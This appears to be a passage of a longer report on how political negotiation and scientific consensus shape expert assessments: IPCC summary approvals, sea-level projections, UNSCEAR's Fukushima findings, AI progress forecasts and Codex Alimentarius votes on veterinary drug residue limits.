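#### What the method cannot detect

A more basic limit of the method is that word counts do not measure how strong a warning is. In the 2022 session on cutting emissions, Saudi Arabia intervened seven times to add "unabated" to sentences about reducing emissions. Unabated fossil fuels are those burned without measures such as capturing most of the carbon dioxide. Calling for cuts only to unabated fossil fuels is weaker than calling for cuts to all fossil fuels, but adding the word increases the word count.

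Added length can also make a summary's message harder to find. That 2022 summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and Hughes suspects that some governments may have wanted to make it harder to use.

The coding of purposes cannot separate correction from dilution, because it shows that a change concerned qualification but not whether the change made the finding more or less certain. The coding also covers only one summary, and three of the paper's four authors had helped edit the report that the summary belongs to. They knew why each change was made, but they had reasons to see the process favourably.

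For the other seven summaries, the comparison does not separate changes authors made after written comments from changes governments made during the approval session, or identify which government asked for any change. Approval usually lengthens these summaries and occasionally removes large parts of them, but the figures do not establish how often it weakens the sentences that remain.

### The figures governments deleted in 2014

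The best-known removal took place in Berlin in April 2014, during approval of the summary on cutting emissions. The draft included figures showing emissions by region and by country income group. After a contact group discussed them over three days without agreement, governments deleted the figures and all the related paragraphs. Mach and colleagues count three deleted figures, and Hughes counts four. The summary also lost its references to the parts of the underlying report that covered the deleted material.

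The dispute was about who should cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had required cuts only from developed countries. By 2014 governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and the division between developed and developing countries was open to change. Developed countries wanted to group countries by income. Some developing countries with fast-growing economies and emissions wanted to keep the old division.

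Governments' written comments show that both sides had been trying to remove blame. In one comment, a government called a sentence about developed countries' responsibility for past emissions "biased and factually incorrect". Another was a request to delete a phrase about the rapid growth of emissions from countries outside the Kyoto limits. China complained that the draft highlighted recent emissions "in a selective manner" and ignored population.

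Some of the authors made their case in *Science* that year and published the deleted figures there. One complaint was that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers instead of *for* them. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi proposed giving more attention to the underlying chapters and the technical summaries, which governments do not negotiate line by line.

Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, also writing in *Science*, called the grouping of countries "perhaps the single most contentious issue" in the climate talks. They wanted authors to work more closely with governments on future summaries rather than insulate themselves from politics. The delegates who opposed the figures said at the session that they feared negotiators would use the summary in the talks on a new agreement.

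The delegates' objection was reasonable, because emissions data do not determine how to group countries. But the usual remedy for a one-sided grouping is to show a second one beside it. Under consensus, each side could refuse the other's preferred figures, and deletion was the only result that neither side had to accept as a defeat. Specialists could still find the figures in the underlying report, but the summary no longer had a usable account of where emissions were growing.

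The passage on international cooperation shrank by two thirds at the same session. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped draft it, complained in a letter to the IPCC's leadership and later published the letter on a blog with the deleted text. He wrote that government representatives in small groups "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances".

Both deletions fit the prediction that governments remove statements of blame first. Hedging was reported in the other highly contested summary, the 2007 one on impacts. After China and Saudi Arabia objected, the session lowered the stated certainty of one finding, and a lead author reportedly walked out, although accounts differ.

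### Who asked for what in 2023

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives a closer view of how governments approved the summary of the 2023 synthesis report, because it names those that spoke in the full session. Authors had taken much of the draft word for word from summaries governments had already approved, but the session in Interlaken, Switzerland, still finished two days late. The table lists eight of the disputes.

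| Subject | Who asked for what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide at its highest level in at least 2 million years | India asked to delete it, since it gave policymakers nothing to act on; 19 governments objected | Kept unchanged |
| Carbon dioxide and methane named in a sentence on what causes warming | India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia asked to delete the two names | Moved to a footnote giving each gas's contribution |
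| A figure tracing the path from emissions to warming | France and 15 others asked to add it; Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it | Left out |
| Solar and wind power cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions | Denmark, Norway and Germany asked to add this; Saudi Arabia opposed it | A vaguer sentence about costs |
| Fossil fuel infrastructure that would use up the carbon budget for 1.5°C | Saudi Arabia asked to add "without additional abatement" | Added |
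| "Limits" in a heading on adaptation | China asked to delete the word; eight governments objected | Kept |
| Warming expected under current policies | The European Union asked for the best estimate | 3.2°C added, with a range of 2.2–3.5°C |
| When warming will reach 1.5°C | Belize, Canada and others asked for more detail | A probability for single years and a footnote on timing added |

Saudi Arabia and India feature often, but they did not always get their way. Governments that wanted stronger warnings also changed the text. As the theory predicts, governments mostly kept general statements of hazard. For example, the attempt to delete the sentence about 2 million years failed.

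The approved summaries included more numbers than the theory predicts. Governments added figures for expected warming and for the timing of 1.5°C, perhaps because the scientists could cite an exact source in their reports. It is hard to defend an objection to a published figure in front of the scientists who published it.

The sentences that lost detail mostly concerned fossil fuels. After Saudi Arabia objected to wording on the cost of solar and wind power, the authors offered a compromise saying that keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than replacing them. The compromise wording is true and supports the same policy, but it drops the direct comparison. Denmark and its allies were asking for an addition, so governments declined to add a stronger sentence rather than weakening one in the draft.

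The words "without additional abatement" are harder to judge. They make the sentence more precise, since capturing carbon would lower total emissions from existing power plants, but they also imply that countries could keep the plants if they captured enough carbon. Germany asked for an explanation and thought the phrase came close to recommending a policy. The final version of the headline also dropped a comparison with the carbon budget for 2°C, despite protests from Luxembourg and China. The authors replied that the comparison would have needed another sentence and that the text was balanced.

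Authors sometimes introduced cautious wording themselves. Canada and France asked why the draft said that emissions "have been estimated to be" higher in 2010 than in 1990, when the earlier summary had said "were". An author explained that newer research had increased the uncertainty.

Some press accounts of the IPCC's work have also claimed that governments removed a reference to "vested interests". The bulletin's account of the debate on current trends does not support this, though it reports that Belgium, Switzerland and Germany asked why a reference to "political leadership" had disappeared from a list of barriers to adaptation. Such a phrase can disappear without a public request, either when authors revise the draft after written comments or in a side meeting, where the bulletin does not name the countries that speak. The lack of a recorded objection therefore cannot prove that no government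 objected, and a press claim that blames particular governments needs evidence from elsewhere.

#### Time and attendance

The bulletin also shows how delay can favour governments that want less in a text. At the start of the week, France asked for the figure on the causes of warming, and a huddle failed to agree on it. When France raised it again on Sunday, there was no time left to settle it. Canada and Luxembourg complained that the meeting had not made time to discuss this and other figures.

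Many delegates from developing countries had gone home by then because they could not change their travel plans. One said in tears that those who struggled most were the ones leaving.

Even at full attendance, a minority of governments does most of the talking. Hughes counted the interventions that the bulletin recorded during approval of the three working group summaries of the sixth assessment, in 2021 and 2022. The European Union and its members made 24% of them, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. About 30 of the roughly 100 governments that attend took an active part. Many of the others send a single delegate, who cannot be in the main hall and a contact group at the same time.

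### Ownership and its limits

Defenders of line-by-line approval argue that it gives governments a stake in the science. In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told leaders at a UN summit that their governments had approved the latest report and therefore "have full ownership of its contents". Christopher Field, one of Mach's co-authors, and Vicente Barros later argued that this shared ownership is a key reason for the reports' influence. Campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits, where the defendant government's approval of the text helps their case.

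Defenders also argue that approval improves the writing. The IPCC claims in a fact sheet that the process makes statements "as direct, clear and unambiguous as possible". That goes too far, given the vague sentence about energy costs, but two scholars who have studied the sessions and criticise them in other respects support a milder claim. De Pryck finds that most government comments make a summary clearer and sometimes give abstract statements a needed "reality check". Hughes finds that most interventions only replace words or reorder sentences.

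Approval has not stopped the central warning from becoming stronger. Skea lists successive reports' statements on human responsibility for warming. In 1995, the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. By the sixth assessment, it was "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Governments approved both statements line by line, and the evidence grew much stronger between the two reports.

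John Houghton, a former co-chair of the physical science group, wrote in 2007 that no government had changed a summary for political or ideological reasons. The comments and deletions of 2014 contradict this.

#### "Welcome" or "note"

The IPCC's 2018 report on global warming of 1.5°C was a test of whether governments that approve a summary come to treat it as their own. Governments approved the report's summary in South Korea that October. *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018) describes long arguments over equity and gaps in knowledge before the approval. Two governments also put statements on record.

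The United States said that its approval of the summary "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. Saudi Arabia objected to references to national climate pledges, saying the agreed outline had left them out, and asked the panel to remove the relevant sections.

In December 2018 the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, had to decide how to refer to the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming. Most countries wanted to "welcome" it. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia would agree only to "note" it. According to De Pryck, they feared that others could use the word "welcome" to call for stronger action.

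The final decision welcomed the "timely completion" of the report, thanked the scientists, and described the report as "reflecting the best available science", but it did not welcome the findings. Governments that had allowed the summary to be approved two months earlier still refused to treat it as a shared starting point. Approval had fixed the wording of the warning, but each government could still decide how much weight to give it.

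Delegations' ownership of the text also does not guarantee that other politicians understand it. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* reports the finding in its title and adds that little is known about how well members of parliament understand the summaries' key messages.

#### A report without a summary

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) borrowed the IPCC's approach for its Global Environment Outlook, a broad assessment of the state of the environment whose summary it submits to governments for approval. UNEP published the seventh edition in December 2025 without an agreed summary.

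Governments adopted nothing, but the full report was still published in its experts' own words because publication did not depend on an agreed summary. Readers did not get a short version that every government had approved, which campaigners and negotiators could have quoted back to those governments. A government that blocks a summary therefore avoids being tied to a warning, but it cannot keep the warning from the public.

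Separating the report from its summary helps only if governments let experts write the report. At the IPCC, governments must also agree on the report's outline and schedule. Skea's slides from May 2025 show that the panel had agreed on outlines for the three main reports of the seventh assessment, but after three sessions had still not agreed on when the authors should deliver the reports.

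## How much caution do scientists add before governments see the text?

Comparing a draft summary with the approved one shows only what changed after governments received it. The scientists who wrote the draft had already settled their own disagreements, and that process can weaken a warning too. Critics who blame "consensus" for timid climate reports often mean this earlier stage, where consensus is broad agreement among researchers about the evidence and does not depend on whether states object. To test the effect of consensus among scientists, researchers must compare the experts' text with what individual experts believed or with what later happened.

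Requiring experts to agree can exclude high or low estimates of a risk, so it does not always understate the risk. Suppose ten scientists estimate how far the sea will rise by 2100. Eight expect half a metre and two expect two metres. A report limited to what all ten find reasonable will probably give a figure near half a metre, and the two-metre estimate will be left out. If the other two had instead expected almost no rise, their estimate would have been left out in the same way. Agreement will regularly understate risks only if most dissenting estimates are high, or if scientists fear overstating a danger more than understating it.

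### The 2007 sea-level range

Sea level rises as water warms and expands, and as ice on land melts or flows into the ocean. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, assuming that ice would keep flowing from Greenland and Antarctica at roughly its existing rate.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, reconstruct how the authors arrived at this. Computer models of ice sheets were unreliable over periods as short as a century, and new observations had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models simulated. The authors had at least four options:

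- use the models anyway and explain their faults;
- publish several rough estimates and discuss how credible each one was;
- describe the range as a probable lower bound;
- calculate only the processes they understood well, and add a small allowance for ice flow at its existing rate.

The scientists considered publishing rough estimates but decided against it, partly because the research was new and had not yet passed peer review. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

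Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had focused attention on expected outcomes, and that policymakers then anchored on the published numbers. They wanted governments to understand the extreme possibilities that consensus "may exclude or downplay". Michael Oppenheimer knew the process firsthand as a lead author of several IPCC reports. A reply in the same journal, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several of the group's statements misleading and disputed that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC authors to understate the risk.

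Several of the 2007 authors later told Brysse's team that the range was the best judgment possible with the information they had. That defends the calculation better than it defends the presentation. The report explained what the range left out, but people remember and quote "0.59 metres" more easily than an explanation about ice flow. *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise* (Abraham, 2013) reported that a new study and the IPCC's next assessment both showed the earlier projections to be too low.

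Later research therefore supports the critics about the number, but it does not establish the cause, because a single author without usable models would have faced the same problem. Brysse and colleagues attribute the choice to the particular group of scientists, the panel's guidelines and the state of the research, none of which is government editing.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues think the sea-level case is typical. They argue that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one, because their profession values restraint and treats emotion as a threat to judgment. They call this habit "erring on the side of least drama". They support the argument with earlier reviews that compared climate projections with observations or with later expert views.

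| Subject | How it compared with the projections |
|---|---|
| Sea level | Rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006; the IPCC's 2001 report had projected under 2 mm |
| Global temperature | Within the range projected in 2001, in its upper part |
| Arctic sea ice in summer | Shrank faster than the models projected |
| Heat taken up by the surface ocean, 1963–2003 | 50% more than earlier calculations |
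| Rainfall in wet regions | Intensified faster than predicted |
| Strongest hurricanes | Ten experts later reached a similar view, slightly weaker on one point |

The pattern is clearer for ice and water than for temperature, which the projections mostly got right. The evidence is also thinner than the number of reviews suggests. Two of the main reviews used much of the same data, and some of the underestimates overlap because warmer oceans and melting ice both raise sea level. Oppenheimer, who led the 2007 critique, was one of the paper's four authors.

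RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, was unconvinced for a different reason. It argued that examples such as the ice sheets show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. If so, scientists leave out whatever they cannot calculate, and they understate a risk whenever the missing process would have made it worse. Frozen soils fit this explanation well, because nobody could yet model the effect of their thawing, and scientists could leave it out without any fear of drama. These soils hold more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, but by 2009 no IPCC projection had included the warming that would follow if they thawed and released it.

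Brysse's team also interviewed scientists between 2008 and 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped announce the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, suggested that climate scientists' best guesses for many scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to two IPCC reports, thought that each had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. Two remarks cannot show how common this was, but both suggest that the reports understated some scientists' concerns. Hansen (2007), a climate modeller, suspected that money played a part, because scientists who played down the danger seemed to do better at winning research funds.

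#### Unlikely disasters

Patt (1997), in *Assessing Extreme Outcomes*, tested whether the purpose of an assessment affects how it covers unlikely disasters, using the example of a sudden collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Such a collapse could raise the sea by five metres or more, and one glaciologist at the time put the chance at about 0.1% over the next century or two. A 0.1% chance of a five-metre rise adds only 5 millimetres to the expected rise. A report that gives only expected outcomes can therefore leave out the collapse, even though a collapse would flood coastal cities around the world.

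Patt collected 38 climate assessments published between 1981 and 1997 and sorted them by purpose. Some were written to reach agreement among a broad panel, as IPCC reports are, some to advise the organisation that paid for them, and others to argue for one side. Patt recorded whether each one left out the collapse, mentioned it briefly or discussed it in detail.

Patt found that, after adjusting for length and year of publication, the agreement-seeking assessments were the least likely to mention the collapse. Advocates often mentioned it but never discussed it in detail. The advisory assessments were the most likely to discuss it in detail.

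Patt's explanation is that people handle tiny probabilities badly, dismissing or inflating them. Members of a broad panel would disagree about how to present such a risk and worry that it might discredit the rest of the report, so they leave it out. The statistics fit this explanation but cannot test anyone's motives. Patt also did the sorting and scoring alone, and the sample is small. In addition, the US Department of Energy had commissioned some advisory studies specifically on sea level, so these would have discussed the ice sheet regardless of how agreement was reached. Patt returned to the subject in a 1999 journal article, *Extreme outcomes*.

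Even so, this is the most direct evidence that agreement among experts has its own effect, because the assessments drew on the same research but differed in how their authors worked.

### Warnings that went too far

Scientists have also overstated risks. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming than later occurred, and its middle estimate for sea level rise was also too high. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry behind the warning was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues use the episode to explain why scientists fear overstatement more than understatement. They know of no comparable case in which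 environmentalists attacked scientists for being too mild.

The best-known overstatement in a climate assessment is the claim in the IPCC's 2007 report on impacts that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high". The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF and had no sound research behind it. Glaciers of that size could not melt so quickly. In January 2010 the IPCC acknowledged that the estimate was poorly substantiated.

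The 2035 date appeared in a chapter of the underlying report, not in the summary that governments approved line by line, so governments neither added the error nor had to agree to it. The error is also hard to reconcile with a uniform habit of least drama, which should have led the authors to check such an alarming claim especially carefully. The same 2007 assessment also included the low sea-level range, so expert caution varied with the people writing and the sources they trusted.

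### "No discernible increase" after Fukushima

Radiation experts have also had to word a disputed risk. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) reviews the evidence for the General Assembly. Its members are states, which send delegations of scientists, so it does not separate experts from governments as clearly as the early stages of an IPCC report do.

In 2012 UNSCEAR advised against multiplying very low radiation doses by large numbers of people to estimate how many would fall ill. The United Nations record of a General Assembly meeting that year gives its reasons. Cancer appears long after exposure, and doctors cannot tell a cancer caused by radiation from any other. Researchers can attribute a higher cancer rate to radiation only if the rise is larger than the statistical uncertainty. The committee accepted that health authorities might still need such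 estimates to compare options, provided they treated the resulting cases as notional.

Suppose 100,000 people receive a small dose that will cause 50 cancers, and 35,000 of them would get cancer anyway. The 35,000 typically varies by about 150 either way through chance alone, so the 50 extra cancers would not produce a discernible increase in any study of this population, even though they would be real.

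In its 2013 report on the Fukushima nuclear accident, published in full as *Sources, Effects and Risks of Ionizing Radiation* (2014), UNSCEAR expected "no discernible increased incidence" of radiation-related illness among the public or their descendants. Adults in Fukushima Prefecture would receive about 10 millisieverts or less over their lifetimes because of the accident, compared with about 170 from natural sources. But the committee also inferred a higher risk of thyroid cancer for infants and children. It expected a higher cancer risk among more than 160 workers who had received over 100 millisieverts, but said any increase in cases would be indiscernible because the group was so small.

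Objections came from inside the committee as well as outside. *Shocked UNSCEAR members in Belgium protest* (Molitor, 2013) reports that the Belgian delegation thought the draft seemed written to minimise the consequences of the accident. There is little else on record about the dispute, and the English version is a translation by an officer of a physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. According to the UN Information Service, the chair said that the report had the committee's "full confidence".

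Outside critics disagreed with one another. In IPS's *U.N. Downplays Health Effects of Nuclear Radiation* (2013), the Australian doctor Helen Caldicott called the findings ridiculous and claimed that many people had already suffered acute radiation illness. The committee had found no such cases, and its estimates of public exposure were far below the doses that cause it. Other critics argued more convincingly that "no discernible increase" is a poor guide for public health if even small doses carry some risk. A third group wanted the committee to be more reassuring and promise residents that returning home would not raise their risk of cancer.

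UNSCEAR (2015) replied that the phrase meant existing methods would probably be unable to detect extra cases, not that there was no risk or that extra cases could be ruled out. Some readers had already taken the committee's caution as reassurance. The Breakthrough Institute's *‘No Clinically Observable Effects’ From Fukushima Radiation* cited the 2012 advice to support a claim that the standard assumption that risk is proportional to dose does not apply to low doses.

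The wording was accurate, but it described what a study could detect, while most readers wanted to know how many people might fall ill. There is little sign, though, that the committee understated the doses. Later measurements of radioactivity in people's bodies implied internal doses several times lower than it had estimated.

By the time of its 2020 report, the committee knew of no illness among residents that it could attribute directly to radiation, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That agrees with the 2013 forecast but does not rule out extra cases, because the forecast was that any such cases would be undetectable.

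### Forecasts of AI progress

Experts can also underestimate change when they do not have to agree on a text. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts about artificial intelligence with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

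Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult math test, by the end of 2026. His prediction was higher than most, but AI reached 94% by September.

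Todd explains these errors by uncertainty rather than fear of drama. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but it produces forecasts that are too low if the faster trend continues.

The scoring covers a short period, and one unexpected acceleration can make many forecasts wrong at once. It also mostly measures what AI systems can do and how much companies earn from them, not the harm they cause. Most forecasters were right, for example, that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP and employment. But an expert report on AI that bases its risk statements on such forecasts will tend to describe weaker systems than those in use when governments negotiate the wording.

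## How has Codex dealt with food hazards its members dispute?

The longest disputes over food standards at the Codex Alimentarius Commission have been about statements that something is safe, whereas governments negotiating climate summaries mostly argue over warnings. The UN's food agency (FAO) and the WHO set up the Commission, which first met in 1963. It now has 188 member countries plus the European Union, according to WebWire's *Forty-ninth session of the FAO/WHO Codex Alimentarius Commission adopts new standards* (2026).

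### How Codex sets a limit

Many of these disputes concern drugs that farmers give to animals to make them grow faster or produce more milk. Codex sets a maximum residue limit for such drugs, which is the highest concentration it recommends that governments allow in a food.

The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives, a group of independent experts, reviews the studies of a drug and sets an acceptable daily intake. *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012) defines this as the amount a person can consume every day for life "without appreciable risk". The committee then estimates how much of the drug people would eat and recommends limits for its residues in meat, liver, kidney and fat. Governments can refuse to adopt those limits, but they do not edit the committee's assessment the way they edit an IPCC summary.

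Ractopamine, a drug that keeps pigs lean, has an acceptable daily intake of up to 1 microgram (a millionth of a gram) per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms for a person weighing 60 kg. The experts estimated that people would actually consume about half that amount.

A residue limit is, in effect, a statement that food is safe up to a certain amount of residue. Meat above the limit is not necessarily dangerous, because the experts also consider how much residue remains when farmers use the drug as recommended.

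A draft limit goes through eight steps.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Commission decides to start work |
| 2 | The secretariat arranges a first draft, using the experts' recommendation |
| 3 | Governments and observers comment |
| 4 | A specialist committee of governments considers the comments |
| 5 | The Commission adopts the text as a draft standard |
| 6 | Governments and observers comment again |
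| 7 | The specialist committee considers the new comments |
| 8 | The Commission adopts the final standard |

The Commission often skips Steps 6 and 7 when nobody objects. If every effort at consensus fails, a simple majority of the votes cast can adopt a standard. A text that the Commission neither adopts nor abandons can stay at Step 8 indefinitely.

Codex limits do not bind governments, as a British minister told Parliament in 1995, noting that Europe had banned growth hormones since 1988 (Hansard, 1995). But the WTO agreements that took effect that year presume that a national food rule based on a Codex standard is lawful, while a government with a stricter rule may have to defend it with scientific evidence. A government that bans a drug therefore has a reason to keep Codex from publishing any limit for it.

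### Opposite results in 1995

At its 1995 session, six months after the WTO agreements took effect, the Commission had draft limits for five growth hormones ready for final adoption. Spain, speaking for the EU's members, asked for a delay, partly because the European Community was organising a scientific conference on the subject later that year.

According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the session, the motion to adjourn failed by 28 votes to 31, with 5 abstentions. The United States requested a secret ballot, and the Commission adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions.

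The next dispute was over bovine somatotropin, a hormone that increases cows' milk production. The draft text was even more reassuring, because the experts had concluded that no numerical limit was necessary. Spain again proposed an adjournment, and this time the motion passed by 33 votes to 31, with 6 abstentions. Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea had opposed the first motion but supported this one, while the United Kingdom, Iraq and Kenya switched the other way. If one supporter of the motion had voted against it, the vote would have been tied and the debate would have continued.

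The standard on rBST was delayed for decades. European governments led the opposition that blocked it again in 1997, according to Consumers Union, an American consumer group that welcomed the result. By 2003 the Commission was leaving the text at Step 8 only because nobody had asked to change its status. In 2015, after a third expert assessment and a long debate, the Commission still did not adopt it, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015).

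The hormone vote angered the European Community's observer, who said the secret ballot contradicted the Commission's promises of transparency and warned that the Community might rethink its part in Codex. Spain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland distanced themselves from the warning, and the United Kingdom distanced itself from the whole statement.

The Commission also adopted four statements of principle on the role of science that year. Under the fourth, members that agree on the necessary level of health protection but differ on other matters may "abstain from acceptance" of a standard without preventing its adoption. The EU's members had proposed deleting that paragraph. Abstaining would let them keep their own laws, but it would not stop Codex from publishing a limit that exporters could use to challenge those laws.

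### Ractopamine and the vote on whether to vote

The experts recommended limits for ractopamine in 2004 and confirmed their findings in 2006 and 2010. The limits remained at the last step for years, starting in 2008 by one account and 2010 by another. The Commission's 2011 report, from which the University of Reading (2011) published an extract, sets out the arguments on both sides.

Supporters argued that the experts had reviewed all the available data three times and that further delay would undermine science-based standards. They also expected the drug to help farmers meet growing demand for meat.

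Opponents raised scientific and other objections. The EU relied on a 2009 opinion from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which found the main human study, of six men, too weak to support an acceptable intake. The experts' secretariat replied that EFSA had reviewed their published evaluation rather than the original data. China was concerned about residues in pig lungs, which many Chinese people eat, and said it could consider the limits once the experts had assessed that risk. Some countries also objected to drugs that only promote growth and wanted Codex to take consumers' concerns into account.

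China's objection had some support in the evidence. The experts said that higher residues in lung did not indicate a health concern because people generally eat lung in place of other meat. But they also accepted that lung might need a separate limit if people ate a lot of it, according to a paper on the American Institute in Taiwan (2012) website. The proposed limits did not cover lung, so the dispute was partly about which foods the reassurance covered, as well as whether it was true.

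The United States asked for a vote on adoption in 2011, and the Commission first had to decide whether it had made every effort to reach consensus. Some delegations supported the limits but thought a vote would damage Codex's credibility. In a secret ballot, the Commission decided not to vote on adoption, by 68 votes to 59 with 9 abstentions.

In 2012 Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot, a procedure the European Community's observer had criticised in 1995. The USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that the Commission agreed by 68 votes to 64 to vote on adoption, then adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with 7 abstentions. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) gives the same tally for the adoption vote.

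The limits were 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. The WHO said these levels would have "no impact on human health". One switched vote would have left the limits without a majority.

### Zilpaterol, from the first list to the final vote

Opponents tried to stop the next growth promoter at a much earlier stage. Zilpaterol, a drug for fattening cattle, met the criteria for an expert assessment, but the EU and others opposed putting it on the experts' priority list. They argued that an assessment would waste time and money because the EU would block consensus anyway. If they had succeeded, later readers would have had no expert finding or draft limit to compare with the outcome.

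The Commission put zilpaterol on the list in 2012, after FAO's lawyer advised that the Commission had consistently listed drugs that met the criteria. The experts later recommended limits, but the specialist committee, meeting online and unable to vote, could not agree on them.

Steve Wearne, the Commission's British chair, then planned a series of votes. His letter to members, *Conduct of discussions at CAC45* (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2022), explains that a simple majority could adopt the limits at Step 5, but suspending the rules to go straight to Step 8 required two thirds. The first vote passed easily. The second fell three votes short, according to Leprêtre (2022), a food regulation specialist at a law firm, so the Commission had to wait another year.

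Wearne and colleagues consulted roughly 90 members before the 2023 session, where the Commission again agreed that the experts' assessment was a "robust basis" for limits in muscle, liver and kidney. Thailand did not dispute the assessment but worried about people who ate other organs, as China had with ractopamine.

Nine members, including China, Russia and the EU, still firmly opposed moving the limits to Step 8. By then the main dispute had shifted from the science to the effect the limits would have on trade, and the opponents could accept a general endorsement of the experts' work in the meeting's report.

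Late in the talks, the United Kingdom proposed a compromise footnote saying that countries should trade meat produced with zilpaterol only by mutual agreement. China and Thailand were interested, but the United States, Canada, Brazil and others opposed it, arguing that it would devalue the standard and that countries already had the right to set their own import rules. The EU offered to let the limits move to Step 8 if the Commission then left them there, as it had done with somatotropin.

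The Commission could not reach consensus on advancing the limits to Step 8 or on adopting them, so it voted on each. It advanced them by 86 votes to 51 and adopted them by 88 to 49, with 11 abstentions each time, according to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023) and Leprêtre (2024).

| Year | Question | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Postpone the hormone limits? | 28 | 31 | No |
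| 1995 | Adopt the hormone limits? | 33 | 29 | Yes |
| 1995 | Postpone the somatotropin text? | 33 | 31 | Yes |
| 2011 | Vote on the ractopamine limits? | 59 | 68 | No |
| 2012 | Vote on the ractopamine limits? | 68 | 64 | Yes |
| 2012 | Adopt the ractopamine limits? | 69 | 67 | Yes |
| 2023 | Advance the zilpaterol limits? | 86 | 51 | Yes |
| 2023 | Adopt the zilpaterol limits? | 88 | 49 | Yes |

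#### What the possibility of a vote changed

The Commission adopted the experts' numbers unchanged for both ractopamine and zilpaterol, so the fallback vote made the limits neither stricter nor looser. The possibility of a vote had more effect on the footnote. If adoption had required consensus, supporters of the limits would have had to choose between accepting the footnote and having no standard, but because they would probably win a vote, they could refuse the footnote.

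The Commission's treatment of wine at the same session supports this explanation. Members reached consensus in a long dispute over wine additives by adding a note acknowledging that some of them follow a stricter winemaking code, although they agreed that the note would set no precedent. The comparison is not exact, because FAO and WHO lawyers generally advise against notes that describe how a standard was adopted instead of what it requires.

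In 2011 some supporters of the ractopamine limits opposed holding a vote. This weakened the threat of one, so opponents of the limits had little reason to compromise. A group of 11 members and 2 observers had already spent months looking for a solution without success. Before the 2023 session, Wearne told members that a lost vote on final adoption would be "the end of the discussions", so neither side could count on another delay.

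### Who benefits from the lack of a limit

Without a Codex limit, governments that banned these drugs faced one fewer standard that could be used against them in trade disputes. The veto therefore protected an existing, cautious policy by blocking a reassuring statement.

Disagreement can also delay a restriction, as it did in 2003 with ochratoxin A, a toxin that mould produces in grain. The EU wanted a limit of 5 micrograms per kilogram. India, supported by many delegations, wanted a looser one, citing the experts' finding that the difference in risk between 5 and 20 micrograms was negligible. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of its 2003 session, there was no consensus, and the limit went back for more work. The limit for raw wheat, barley and rye is now 5 micrograms, as the EU had proposed.

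Once the Commission adopts a limit, the same inertia keeps it in place. According to Jukes (2023), in *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission*, the vote on zilpaterol closed the debate unless new data appear and members want to reopen it. A vote can therefore shift the burden of persuasion from a limit's supporters to its opponents.

Not every objection leads to a vote. In 2022 more than 50 countries, including almost all of Africa, recorded reservations about a limit of 15 parts per billion for aflatoxins, which are cancer-causing mould toxins, in food aid for young children. The limit for similar food sold commercially was 10. The experts' secretariat said both levels protected health, and the Commission adopted the higher limit without a vote. The opponents of zilpaterol were fewer, but they forced a vote by refusing to settle for reservations.

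### Precaution without a precautionary principle

Members also disagreed about what Codex should do when the evidence is incomplete. The EU wanted Codex's general rules to recognise precaution as a reason to act before the science is settled. The United States and other exporters feared that governments would use such a rule to justify trade barriers.

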